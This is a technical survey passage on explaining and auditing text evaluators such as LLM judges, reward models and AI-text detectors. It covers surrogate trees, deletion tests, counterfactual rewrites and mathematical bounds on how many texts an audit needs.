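In a tree fitted to the earlier judge, a "yes" to this question marks a rare kind of case. JEV returns "yes" ten times as often, so many ordinary cases end up on a branch meant for unusual ones. A provider that updates a judge without notice could therefore break a tree, and readers couldn't tell from the wording of its questions.

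When the tree does fit its judge, it makes mistakes easier to locate. Gao and colleagues applied it to a Chinese advertising rule that bans claims that a product makes people taller but exempts products for children. When JEV was asked about the whole rule in a single question, it wrongly flagged 24 of 65 product listings. With separate questions for the claim and the exemption, the tree wrongly flagged only 5, but it missed 3 of the 18 real violations. In one of these, JEV recognised the claim but also applied the exemption, with a probability of 0.51, although the listing didn't mention children. A reviewer can correct that one answer and run the tree again.

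### How large a tree can be, and how far to trust its splits

A tree of depth d can have up to 2^d leaves, so a depth of 3 allows 8 and Tilia's maximum of 10 allows 1,024. Size matters less to someone who wants to understand a single decision, because they only need to follow one path. On a task with 77 kinds of banking questions, one of Gao and colleagues' trees had 309 nodes, but classifying a case took fewer than eight of the tree's yes-or-no tests on average. Someone who wants to learn the judge's general policy would have to read the whole tree.

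Rule lists can be harder to follow than trees, even though they look simpler, because readers easily overlook that each rule applies only if all the earlier ones have failed. Bastani and colleagues tested this with 46 graduate students who knew machine learning. On a question about which parts of an explanation were relevant to patients on arthritis medication, 91% answered correctly with a tree of 31 nodes, compared with 65% with a much shorter rule list. GELPE has the same problem, since the last of its 32 YouTube rules applies only if the other 31 have failed.

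Two nodes in the ShARC tree split on a question whose answer never changes the decision, so removing them would make the tree smaller without changing any prediction. They used up a query in 1,786 of the test cases. Such a split can still produce an information gain. If 90% of the cases on one branch and 60% on the other need more information, the split makes the groups purer, but both branches lead to the same prediction.

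*Making Sense of LLM Decisions* (Wei, Fazli and Zhu, 2026) explains a language model's classifications with a surrogate based on typical sentences, called prototypes, instead of a long list of conditions.

The choice of splits is often less certain than it looks in a diagram. In the three-unit example, starting the tree with the claim instead of the citation lowers R² from 0.94 to 0.92, and the two trees' predictions never differ by more than 0.05. If the evaluator didn't give the citation its separate 0.1, the two units would be tied for the first split, and a little noise in the scores would determine which one the tree used.

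Bastani and colleagues measured this instability by growing ten trees for the diabetes model and comparing them node by node. With 2,000 new samples for each choice of split, an average of 52% of nodes were identical between two trees, and with 20,000 samples, 67% were. With the older method that discards unsuitable samples, the figures were only 22% and 25%. The trees for text evaluators in this section were grown from fixed collections of texts, without extra queries near each split, so their lower levels are probably less stable.

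Predictions can also change. Gao and colleagues raised the accuracy of their ShARC tree by 3.3 points by adding questions aimed at its errors. The new tree corrected 975 decisions but got 701 wrong that the old one had got right, so the outcome changed in at least a fifth of cases.

A feature's absence from the tree doesn't show that the evaluator ignores it. If two features carry nearly the same information, a tree that splits on one gains little from splitting on the other, which may not appear at all. Fitting many trees to resampled texts, as Li did, and counting how often each feature appears near the top helps to reveal such substitutes. Counterfactual rewrites are needed to find out which of them the evaluator uses, as with correlated factors in a regression.

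## Testing whether an explanation is true of the evaluator

In principle, researchers can easily check a surrogate tree by comparing its predictions with the evaluator's scores on new texts. A list of important words doesn't predict scores, so to test one, researchers have to decide what should happen if the list is right. They might assume, for example, that the score should drop when the top word is removed. Any such test can mislead if its assumption is wrong.

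### Removing the top-ranked words

Let r be the k highest-ranked tokens of a text x. Two common measures are

comprehensiveness = M(x) − M(x without r)

sufficiency = M(x) − M(r alone)

Comprehensiveness should be high, because removing the words that raised the score should lower it. Sufficiency should be close to zero, because those words alone should nearly reproduce the score.

The three-unit evaluator from earlier sections scores a text as 0.2 + 0.1a + 0.1c + 0.4bc, where a is a polite opening, b a claim and c its citation. Shapley values rank the citation first, the claim second and the opening third. For k = 1, comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both 0.5, so the explanation passes the first test but fails the second. For k = 2, comprehensiveness is still 0.5, but sufficiency improves to 0.1.

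Insertion and deletion tests avoid the choice of k by averaging over all values. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, write them as

insertion = (1/n) Σ M(the k highest-ranked tokens alone)

deletion = (1/n) Σ M(the k lowest-ranked tokens alone)

where n is the number of tokens and the sums run from k = 1 to n. A good ranking has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. These are the results for three rankings of the same units:

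| Ranking, most important first | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Citation, claim, opening | 0.60 | 0.47 |
| Citation, opening, claim | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Claim, citation, opening | 0.57 | 0.50 |

The Shapley ranking, in the first row, has the best insertion score of the six possible rankings. The second row, which puts the polite opening above the claim, scores better on the deletion test because, once the citation is gone, the claim adds nothing to the evaluator's score while the opening still adds 0.1. Which ranking is better therefore depends on the test, even for an evaluator with three inputs and no noise.

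Damaged text is a bigger problem with real evaluators. Schoenegger and colleagues removed words from documents of 50 to 150 words and checked whether three detectors of machine-generated text still labelled them correctly. For documents the detectors had initially labelled correctly, removing the ten words with the highest Owen values lowered accuracy by 50 percentage points, removing LIME's top ten lowered it by 47, and removing ten random words lowered it by 51. Without the random baseline, the 50-point drop would have looked like strong evidence for the explanations. The researchers had warned that missing words might themselves affect such a detector's verdict.

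The test is also circular when the explainer and the tester mask words in the same way. If the test deletes the top word of a leave-one-out ranking, no other ranking can do better, for any evaluator. In "Die Dinge bekamen kompliziert", deleting "Die" lowers the BLEU score far more than deleting the actual mistake, "bekamen". An explainer that deletes words therefore gets the best possible score for ranking "Die" first, while one that correctly ranks "bekamen" first fails. Testers can reduce this problem by using several replacements, including ones the explainer didn't use.

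### What a Shapley ranking can't settle

Li and colleagues combine the two tests into a single goal, which is to find the set of units S that maximises

½ (M(S alone) − M(everything except S))

They then prove a limit for every importance method that satisfies the linearity axiom, including Shapley and Banzhaf values. With more than three units, there are always two sets for which the importance scores can't reliably show which does better. Any decision rule based on those scores has a lowest probability of being right when the first set is better, and another when it isn't. These two probabilities add up to at most 1, which tossing a coin also achieves.

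This happens because n importance scores can't preserve all the information in 2ⁿ evaluator scores. For example, one evaluator might give a third of a point for each of three facts, while another gives one point only if all three are present. Each fact has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both cases. But keeping two facts instead of one raises the first evaluator's score from 1/3 to 2/3 and leaves the second's at zero.

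The result describes the worst case, so it doesn't show that Shapley rankings are usually bad. A second result shows that the k words with the highest Shapley values are the best choice of k words for the linear formula that best fits the evaluator under a particular weighting of the masked texts. The ranking is therefore about as trustworthy as that formula, whose fit we can measure.

Li and colleagues also present a method that searches for the best set directly and gives up linearity. On nine tabular datasets, it clearly beat Shapley-type rankings on insertion and was competitive on deletion. The method optimises a goal closely related to these tests, which weakens the results as evidence of faithfulness. It also needs the structure of a decision tree, so it could explain a surrogate tree but not a neural evaluator.

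### Explaining a model whose reasons are known

A *planted-cause test* applies an explainer to a case where the tester already knows the reason for the output. In the simplest version, the evaluator is a handwritten rule. Mardaoui and Garreau, for example, showed what LIME returns for a model that checks for the word "food". For a neural evaluator, the tester can plant the cause in the text instead.

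Schoenegger and colleagues kept the beginning of each document and had a language model write a new ending, replacing more of the text until the detector's verdict changed. The new ending must have caused the change, so an accurate explanation of the new verdict should give its words more importance on average than the words of the beginning. This was true in 77% of cases for Owen values, 59% for LIME, 50% for random scores and only 29% for Anchor, which looks for a few words that are enough to keep the verdict the same.

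A faithful explanation can still fail this test, because the ending changed the verdict but did not necessarily contribute most of the score. If the beginning had already brought the score close to the detector's threshold, the ending may have added only the small amount needed to cross it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives language models two conflicting documents, so the answer indicates which one the model used. An explanation passes if it ranks words from that document above words from the other. A method called MechLight passed in most cases and did better than integrated gradients and attention weights. The methods also showed opposing biases towards a document's position, which could come from the models or from the explainers. The same test would suit an LLM judge given two contradictory reference answers.

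Failing a planted-cause test is more informative than passing one. An explainer that can't find an obvious cause is unlikely to find a subtle one. An explainer that passes may still fail on real evaluators, because they probably depend on many weak cues at once, which are much harder to plant.

### Two explainers, different top words

When the true reasons are unknown, a natural way to check an explanation is to compare it with one from a second explainer. The two often pick different words, and they can also rank the same words differently. Suppose one explainer's top three words are "moving", "powerful" and "story", in that order, and the other's are "powerful", "moving" and "story". *Feature agreement*, the share of top words that both lists contain, is 1. *Rank agreement*, which also requires each word to have the same position in both lists, is 1/3.

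*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) found rank agreement below 0.1 for most pairs of methods on text. Rank agreement is a strict measure, and random rankings of a 100-word text would score 0.01. Correlations between whole rankings were higher. LIME's correlations with the other methods were 0.4 to 0.6, and Kernel SHAP's were 0.2 to 0.4. For a summarization model, *Let's Agree to Disagree* (2024) found a rank correlation of 0.64 between attention weights and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input. The correlation between attention weights and LIME was only 0.1.

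Studies also differ on which methods agree most. In *The Disagreement Problem*, gradient-based methods agreed best with one another. In *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023), LIME and Owen values agreed best, and pairs that included integrated gradients or gradient times embedding agreed least. For most pairs, agreement rose as the lists got longer. Some of this rise is expected by chance, since two random rankings of a 20-word text share on average a quarter of their top five words and half of their top ten.

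Two lists can disagree without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey recommend first checking whether both methods explain the same output in the same units, whether they treat missing words the same way, and how large each method's approximation error is. The disagreement is genuine only if all of these match. Most reported disagreements, such as those between plain gradients and Kernel SHAP, don't meet this condition because the methods calculate different quantities.

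In the three-unit example, for instance, the narrow and wide LIME kernels gave the claim different weights, and neither weight was wrong. But two runs of LIME with identical settings estimate the same quantity, so if they produce different top words, at least one of the rankings contains sampling error. A Kernel SHAP estimate that differs from the exact Shapley values for the same masked texts also contains sampling error.

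Agreement between methods doesn't prove that an explanation is faithful either. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) found mostly weak correlations between methods on DistilBERT, a small language model. The exceptions were integrated gradients with Grad-SHAP and DeepLIFT with Deep-SHAP, which correlated moderately, and in each pair the second method's software builds on the first. *Order in the Court* (2021) concludes that rank correlation between methods doesn't measure their quality, although researchers had used it both to defend and to attack attention weights as explanations.

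Disagreement can also come from the models instead of the explainers. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared tree-based and linear models that make the same predictions on 24 datasets, and found that their importance scores differed systematically under both SHAP and LIME. Collecting more data would not remove the difference. So although a tree-based surrogate and a linear one may imitate an evaluator equally well, their importance scores describe the surrogates and may not match the evaluator's own.

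### Rewriting one property

Deletion tests damage the text, and none of the tests described so far can check an explanation such as "the first answer won because it was clearer". Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024) test such explanations with counterfactual rewrites in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*. A language model takes two responses that a reward model has compared and rewrites them along 15 fixed attributes, such as clarity, correctness and informativeness. The reward model then compares the new versions.

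If rewriting the winning text to be less clear makes it lose, the rewrite is a *counterfactual* explanation of the original preference. If the text still wins, the rewrite is a *semifactual*. Counting how often changing each attribute reverses the preference across many pairs shows which attributes the reward model is sensitive to overall.

Whether a preference reverses also depends on the winner's lead, as does a word's importance when it is measured on the probability scale. A fair comparison between attributes or reward models must therefore use the same pairs, or report the change in reward along with the reversals.

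The fixed list is also a limitation. If a reward model gives higher scores to answers that end by asking the user for more detail, a test of clarity and correctness may never reveal it.

### Editing the winner and the loser

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) replaces the fixed list with a language model that writes its own explanations. Given a winning and a losing response, this explainer lists behaviours, called *mechanisms*, that might account for the difference, such as "directly answers the question before providing additional context". He, Wu and colleagues test each mechanism with two edits. Adding the behaviour to the losing response should raise its reward, and removing it from the winning response should lower its reward.

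The researchers also use these tests as training data. The explainer first learns from mechanisms written by GPT-4o for 4,825 pairs. It then proposes several mechanisms for each of 4,000 pairs, and further training makes it favour those that pass both tests over those that don't. For the evaluation, it wrote three mechanisms for each of 300 new pairs. The table gives the results for the first target model, FsfairX, with an explainer based on Qwen3-4B:

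| Source of the mechanisms | Adding raised the reward | Removing lowered the reward | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive method | 27.4% | 28.3% | 21.1% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 43.5% | 35.6% |
| RewardExplainer before feedback | 45.0% | 42.5% | 32.3% |
| RewardExplainer | 65.3% | 58.6% | 48.4% |

For the other two reward models, 41.4% and 42.9% of the same explainer's mechanisms passed both tests, compared with 35.0% and 38.1% of GPT-4o's. Feedback from the reward model helps, but even the best explainer fails at least one test about half the time.

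A success rate of 27% for the contrastive method is far below the 50% expected if edits moved the reward up or down at random. The likely reason is that a mechanism apparently counts as a failure when the procedure makes no edit for it. The procedure makes an edit only if the behaviour is clearly present in the winner and absent or much weaker in the loser, and a broad attribute such as "clarity" will often not meet that condition.

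One way to adjust for this is to look only at mechanisms whose removal lowered the reward, since these must have qualified. Adding the behaviour also worked for 83% of these mechanisms with RewardExplainer, 82% with GPT-4o and 74% with the contrastive method. Much of RewardExplainer's lead may therefore come from naming behaviours that distinguish the two responses, rather than from better identifying which differences affect the reward.

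Any change in the right direction counts as a success, however small. In one example, removing an invitation to specify the type of wave lowered the reward from 4.63 to 4.31.

More importantly, the evaluation has no baseline for edits unrelated to the mechanism. A losing response often has faults that a rewrite could fix, and a winning response has strengths that a rewrite could spoil, so both tests may be biased towards success whatever the mechanism. He and colleagues did produce random edits for a separate check, in which language models rated how precisely each rewrite changed only the intended behaviour. The random edits scored between 1.8 and 4.2 out of 10, while the main procedure's edits scored above 9. But the results of this check do not include the effect of random edits on the reward.

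Their examples show why high ratings for precision aren't enough. One losing response to "Why can cattle fly?" says in the same sentence that cattle have wings or the ability to fly and that they can't naturally fly. To make it answer directly, the editor put "No—cattle cannot fly" at the start, and the reward rose from 0.3 to 3.0. The reward could have risen because the answer became more direct or because the edit added a clear, correct statement to a muddled answer.

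There is some indirect evidence that the mechanisms are real. He et al. picked out the mechanisms unrelated to quality, such as padding an answer with repetition, and added them to the rejected responses in new training pairs. Retraining FsfairX on these pairs raised its accuracy on a test of such tricks from 70.2% to 77.8%, compared with 74.8% after retraining on the same amount of ordinary data. For another reward model, Skywork, the gain over ordinary data was only 0.4 percentage points.

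### Rewriting twice

Language models rarely change only what the instructions mention. GPT-4o, for example, nearly always corrects typing errors while it rewrites a text for some other purpose. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, correct for such side effects by rewriting each text a second time. For a text that has the property under study, the two ways to estimate its effect on the reward R are

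single rewrite: R(original) − R(rewrite without the property)

double rewrite: R(second rewrite, with the property restored) − R(rewrite without the property)

Both texts in the second comparison have been rewritten, so side effects that occur in both cancel out. For a text that lacks the property, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it.

Reber and colleagues tested this on a property that shouldn't affect the reward, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to reviews that did. One of these reviews had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also corrected the errors, and the reward rose to −5.6. A second rewrite restored the vowel but not the errors, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, while comparing the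 two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as it should. Over the whole dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more negative as they added more errors, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero.

For real reward models, comparing the average rewards of long and short responses suggests a strong preference for length, but the double-rewrite estimates were much smaller. Reber and colleagues suggest that the well-known length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons, because longer responses also differ in other ways. They also found that a model designed to reduce several biases of FsfairX, including length bias, had improved less than the simple comparison indicated.

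The researchers prove that the estimate is right on average if two conditions hold. First, the side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. Correcting typing errors meets this condition, but changing the length may not, because a rewriter tends to add words to make an answer more helpful and cut them to make it less helpful. The second rewrite then reverses the change in length as well as the change in helpfulness, so the estimate includes the effects of both. Second, the side effects must change the reward by the same amount whether or not the property is present. Nobody can check the rewrites against a perfect counterfactual, so the researchers judged their quality by reading them.

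The method is inexpensive, and rewriting 25,000 film reviews twice cost about $60. But it estimates an average effect over many texts, so it can't explain a single judgement.

RewardExplainer uses single rewrites, comparing each edited response with its original, but testing in both directions gives some protection against the editor's unintended changes. If the editor's tidying always adds 0.5 points and the mechanism has no effect, the reward rises after both edits and the mechanism fails the removal test. The protection doesn't work if the editor repairs weak responses and damages strong ones. Comparing the edited losing response with a second version that keeps the repair but removes the behaviour would help to detect this.

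### Predicting the next verdict

If people understand a true explanation, they should be better at predicting the evaluator's verdicts. In the user study by Schoenegger and colleagues, participants saw some documents with the detector's verdicts, predicted its verdicts on a second set, saw explanations for the first set, and then predicted the verdicts on the second set again. Accuracy barely changed with Owen values, rose from 69.4% to 69.9% with Anchor, and fell by almost ten percentage points with LIME. Only the fall with LIME was statistically significant.

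No group repeated the predictions without seeing explanations, so practice or tiredness may have affected all the results, though the three methods can still be compared fairly. Of the 36 participants, 27 had never worked with explanation methods, so the results may reflect how hard the explanations were to use as well as how true they were. The GloVE study of guard models also lacked a group without explanations, since everyone in it received rules.

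Prediction tests can also reward untrue explanations, because a property that doesn't affect an evaluator's scores can still predict them. The explanation may also reveal the answer. In one of He and colleagues' tests, a language model sees two responses and a mechanism, and picks the response that fits the mechanism better. It picked the response that the reward model preferred 91.6% of the time with RewardExplainer's mechanisms, compared with 74.6% with GPT-4o's. But the explainer had access to the verdict when it wrote the mechanism. The test checks whether the mechanism fits the winner better than the loser, and a mechanism could pass by describing a difference that had no influence on the reward. A stricter test would use the mechanism to predict the verdict on a new pair.

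Researchers have started to use language models as observers because user studies are slow and expensive. Urban (2026), in *Investigating LLM-as-a-Judge for Explanation Evaluation*, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, tested this on a summarization model rather than an evaluator. The observer, a small LLM judge called Selene-1-Mini, saw three articles with the target model's summaries. It then had to identify that model's summary of a new article among five candidates. In some runs, the examples also named the sentences or phrases that had influenced the target model most. These are the shares of correct answers:

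| Setting | Without explanations | With explanations | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five candidates | 6.2% | 4.2–6.8% | 20% |
| Llama 3's summary removed | 32.2% | 33.4–34.6% | 25% |
| Llama 3's summaries shown as counterexamples | 11.4% | 8.0–9.2% | 20% |

The observer did far worse than chance because it chose Llama 3's fluent, detailed summary more than 80% of the time. It seems to have picked the best summary instead of the one that matched the examples. An observer that doesn't do the task can't show whether the explanations contain useful information, so these results provide little evidence about whether the explanations are faithful.

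Urban also identifies a problem that would remain even with a better observer. News articles put the main facts first, and in one case all the summaries of an article drew on its first two sentences. So even a correct explanation that those sentences influenced the target model would not help an observer recognise that model's summary.

The choice of observer can matter a great deal. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-R1 predicted a model's answers in 1,204 cases. The two observers made the same prediction in only 29% to 36% of cases when the explanations were lists of important words or sentences, compared with 53% when they saw the model's own written reasoning. Exact agreement is a strict standard for free-form answers, but with so much disagreement a single observer is not enough. Before using an observer, researchers can check that its predictions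 improve when it gets an explanation they know to be true, such as the rule behind an evaluator they wrote themselves.

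## What can be proved about explanations and audits of them

The experimental results in the previous section may not hold for another evaluator or collection of texts. Mathematical proofs give firmer answers to a few questions, such as how many texts an auditor needs and what an importance score can't show.

### How many texts a fidelity estimate needs

Suppose a surrogate matches an evaluator's verdicts on a share p of all texts from some source, such as one month of a chatbot's answers. An auditor draws n texts independently from that source and finds a matching share of p̂. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that p̂ is off by Δ or more:

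P(|p̂ − p| ≥ Δ) ≤ 2e^(−2nΔ²)

An estimation error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence requires n to be at least ln(40) / (2 × 0.05²) = 737.8, so 738 texts are enough. An error of at most 0.01 requires 18,445 texts. These numbers don't depend on the length of the texts or the size of the evaluator. The bound also holds for numerical scores if the surrogate's error on each text lies between 0 and 1.

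The auditor has to choose the surrogate before drawing the texts. An auditor who tries 100 surrogates on one sample and reports the best needs 1,659 texts for the same guarantee, because each extra surrogate is another chance of a lucky result.

The guarantee covers texts from one source, and rare kinds of text hardly affect the fidelity score. If 2% of the texts are poems, a surrogate can be wrong about every poem and still have a fidelity of 0.98. The guarantee also assumes that nobody chooses the texts deliberately. At a fidelity of 0.95, someone trying random texts will need about 20 on average to find one that the surrogate gets wrong, and can then write more like it.

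The guarantee may also no longer hold if the evaluator changes. If a new version gives different verdicts on a share q of the texts, fidelity can fall by as much as q. Xu found that two hosting services running the same judge disagreed on 22% of cases, and a change that large could lower a fidelity of 0.95 to 0.73. The bound also doesn't explain why the surrogate and the evaluator agree. If the evaluator calls most texts harmful, a surrogate that always answers "harmful" will have high fidelity, and a test on 738 texts will confirm that high fidelity.

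### What an Anchors rule guarantees

Anchors, the method that did badly in Schoenegger and colleagues' planted-cause test, gives a comparable guarantee for a single verdict. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, look for a short list of words A that is enough to keep the verdict the same. They define the rule's *precision* as

prec(A) = P(M(z) = M(x))

where z is a random variant of the text x that keeps the words in A. The search samples variants until it finds a rule with P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, where τ is usually 0.95 and δ is a small chance of error. If several rules qualify, it prefers the one with the highest *coverage*, the share of texts to which the rule applies.

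Suppose the three-unit evaluator has a pass mark of 0.5 and each unit outside the rule survives with probability 1/2. A rule containing only the citation has a precision of 0.5, because the text passes only if the claim survives too. A rule containing both the claim and the citation has a precision of 1, so it shows that the two work jointly, which LIME's weights did not.

The meaning of the 95% depends on how the variants are generated. Ribeiro and colleagues describe replacing words with similar ones of the same grammatical type. But Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2022) found in *A Sea of Words* that, by default, the standard software replaces each word outside the rule with the token "UNK", independently and with probability 1/2. If a review has 20 words and the rule keeps four, the variants contain eight UNKs on average, and the 95% applies to those damaged texts.

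Such variants contain only words from the original. Ribeiro and colleagues explain a positive verdict on "This movie is not bad" with the rule "not, bad", and take it to mean that any sentence with both words will very probably get a positive verdict. But the guarantee doesn't cover sentences with new words, such as "The acting is not just bad, it is dreadful", where "just" and "dreadful" matter.

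*On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) uses formal methods to find words that keep the verdict the same under every replacement of the other words that the user permits. This guarantee is stronger than one covering 95% of random replacements, but it doesn't extend to replacements the user hasn't permitted. The method can also take a list of words from LIME or Anchors and add the fewest needed to give it the same guarantee.

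### Same importance, opposite behaviour

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that, for a large family of methods, an importance score does not reliably predict what happens when a feature changes, although people often read it that way. If length has a positive score, a slightly longer answer may not do better, and if length has a score of zero, it may still matter.

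The family consists of methods that are both complete and linear. A *complete* method's scores add up to the difference between the model's output for x and its average output over a baseline, which generalizes the efficiency axiom of Shapley values. A method is *linear*, as defined here, if each feature's score depends only on that feature's own function when the model's output is a sum of functions of one feature each. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties. The theorem does not cover plain gradients or LIME.

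Three invented evaluators that respond only to length show the difficulty. The answer to be explained has 300 words and the baseline has 100.

| Evaluator | 100 words | 290 words | 300 words | 310 words | Importance of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.6 |

Any complete method must assign length an attribution of 0.6 in all three cases, since 0.80 − 0.20 = 0.6. Yet adding ten words would raise the score under A, lower it under B and leave it unchanged under C.

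More generally, the theorem shows that for any behaviour within a distance δ of x as one feature varies, and any importance score for that feature, some model has that behaviour and receives that score from every complete and linear method. This is possible because the score depends partly on the baseline, which lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood. Whatever the model does near x, its behaviour further away can be set to produce the chosen score.

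It follows that no decision rule based on the scores can reliably separate two local behaviours. Let the *specificity* be the rule's lowest chance of being right among models with the first behaviour, and the *sensitivity* its lowest chance among models with the second. Then

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

If a rule is guaranteed to recognise at least 90% of cases like A, its guaranteed rate for cases like B is at most 10%. Guessing "A" nine times out of ten without looking at the scores gives the same guarantees. This holds for any class of models that includes simple piecewise linear functions, as moderately sized neural networks do.

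This result assumes features that vary continuously, such as length or the numbers in an embedding, or that at least take more than a few values. It therefore doesn't cover masked words, which are only present or absent, but Li and colleagues give a similar limit on choosing sets of words.

These are worst cases, but Bilodeau and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that real evaluators avoid them. The first is a calculation for very simple curves. For f(x) = ax² − x at x = 1, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution and a baseline of 0.8 or −0.8 with equal chance, the importance score is 0.36a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. Their signs differ when a is between 0.5 and 2.78, which happens 31% of the time. Bilodeau and colleagues put the error rate for curves of this type between a quarter and a half, but that range requires a baseline that averages zero. With a baseline fixed at 0.8,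 the sign would be wrong only 2% of the time.

The second reason is experimental. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables, three of images and none of text. They then used importance scores to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but no method did well on the images.

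### Asking the evaluator directly

For small enough changes the gradient answers the question perfectly, because it is the slope at x. For larger ones, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend dropping the importance score and querying the model at the points in question. Suppose the output can't change by more than L per unit of the feature, and the auditor wants to detect a change of at least ε within a distance δ. Testing n random points never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real change with probability

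1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Direct testing needs many more queries when the question is broader. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, each query has a 40% chance of revealing the change, so five queries give a 92% chance of detecting it. If ten features can change together, the chance per query falls to 0.4¹⁰, about one in 10,000, and a 90% chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 queries.

Querying a text evaluator directly means giving it a counterfactual rewrite. But nobody knows L for an LLM judge, and a single word such as "not" can reverse a verdict. Rewrites therefore give solid evidence about the changes tested and no guarantee about others.

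### Checking explanations from the outside

Applicants whom a company has rejected with the help of an automated screener can't submit thousands of variants. Each has one application, one verdict and one explanation. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, asked what such people could find out by pooling everything they received. Their framework covers evaluators f with two possible verdicts and rests on four definitions:

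- A *local explanation* of the verdict on x is a pair (Rₓ, gₓ), where Rₓ is a region that contains x and gₓ is a simple classifier meant to imitate f there.
- The *local loss* at x is the share of cases in the region where the two disagree, P(gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′) | x′ ∈ Rₓ).
- The *explainability loss* L_γ is the share of cases whose local loss is at least γ, a threshold that the auditor chooses.
- The *locality* λ is the smallest probability, over all x, that a random case falls into Rₓ.

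For example, in the explanation "answers with a citation and more than 200 words pass", the region is the set of answers that meet both conditions, and the classifier always returns "pass". If 8% of those answers fail, the local loss is 0.08, which is acceptable for γ = 0.1. Each leaf of a surrogate tree is also a region with a constant verdict. At the extreme, a global surrogate's region is the whole source, so λ = 1 and the local loss is one minus the surrogate's fidelity. 738 texts are enough to measure this loss.

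Small regions are much harder to audit. If every region contains just one pooled case besides the one being explained, and 10% of those cases contradict their explanation, then every explanation might have a local loss of 0.1, or half might have a loss of 0 and the other half a loss of 0.2. With γ = 0.15, the explainability loss is 0 in the first situation and 0.5 in the second, but the data look the same. Telling them apart requires several cases from the same region.

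The auditor doesn't have to be exact. An estimate counts as accurate if it lies between L_γ(1+ε₁) − ε₂ and L_γ(1−ε₁) + ε₂, so ε₁ allows some blur in the threshold and ε₂ some error in the share. Write ε for the larger of the two. The lower bound, Theorem 4.1, applies when ε₁ and ε₂ are below 1/48, γ is below 1/3 and at least one feature varies continuously (the exact condition is slightly weaker). For every auditor and every λ, there is then an evaluator and an explainer with locality λ such that the auditor's estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 if the number of cases is

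n ≤ c₀ / (ε · λ^(1 − c₁ε))

The proof uses c₀ = 1/2592 and c₁ = 8, and assumes that λ is smaller than ε₂². It refines the two situations above so that no one with too few cases per region can tell them apart. For ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01, a region with fewer than 24 cases gives no information about which situation is real.

The upper bound, Theorem 4.2, describes an auditor that succeeds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is now the chance of failure, after a number of cases of the order of

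1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

apart from logarithmic factors. The proof again supplies the constants. With ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01, γ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the two theorems give these numbers:

| Locality λ | Too few in the worst case | Always enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 12,800 | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 7.4 million | 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10⁻¹² | 4.2 billion | 1.8 × 10²⁰ |

The columns differ too much for the theorems to be useful in planning an audit. Under each theorem, though, the number of cases required grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. The first column is for an evaluator and explainer constructed to be hard to audit, so an ordinary pair may need fewer cases.

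λ can be very small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the cases lie on three concentric spheres in d dimensions and the verdict on the middle sphere differs from the verdict on the other two. Any linear explanation in a ball around a point on the outer sphere either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most a share 3^(1−d) of the cases. With 50 dimensions, that share is about 4 × 10⁻²⁴. LIME has much the same problem on text, because its region consists of copies of one text with words missing, which are unlikely to include anyone else's text.

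Rules that apply to many real texts are easier to audit. Lopardo and colleagues show an Anchors rule for a restaurant review, "great, not, bad, fine", that applies to 12% of the reviews in the collection. If every explanation covered that share of reviews, an auditor who accepts γ = 0.2, ε₁ = 0.5 and ε₂ = 0.1 would need at most about 103,000 reviews. The audit would also use real reviews instead of texts full of UNKs, so it would test the claim readers are likely to take from the rule.

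When several cases have exactly the same explanation, a simpler check is whether they also get the same verdict. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) had proposed this check earlier and called it consistency.

Shapley values don't fit the framework because they come with no region and no local classifier, and so yield no falsifiable predictions about other cases. An auditor who knows the scores of the full and the masked text can check that the values add up to the difference between them, but any invented division of that difference would pass the same check.

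Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider passing an audit, even where one is feasible, necessary but not sufficient for trusting explanations, because a provider can design explanations that agree with the verdicts and still mislead. They conclude that users without access to the model can never guarantee that its explanations are trustworthy.

### What an auditor gains by choosing the queries

Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) reach more hopeful results in *XAudit* by letting the auditor choose the queries, assuming the provider answers truthfully, and asking only whether changing one particular feature ever changes the verdict.

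Without explanations, an auditor can test whether a feature affects the verdict by submitting random pairs of texts that differ only in that feature. If the verdict changes in at least 1% of such pairs, the auditor has a 95% chance of seeing at least one change in 299 pairs. Explanations can reduce the number of pairs needed, depending on the type of explanation and on the model.

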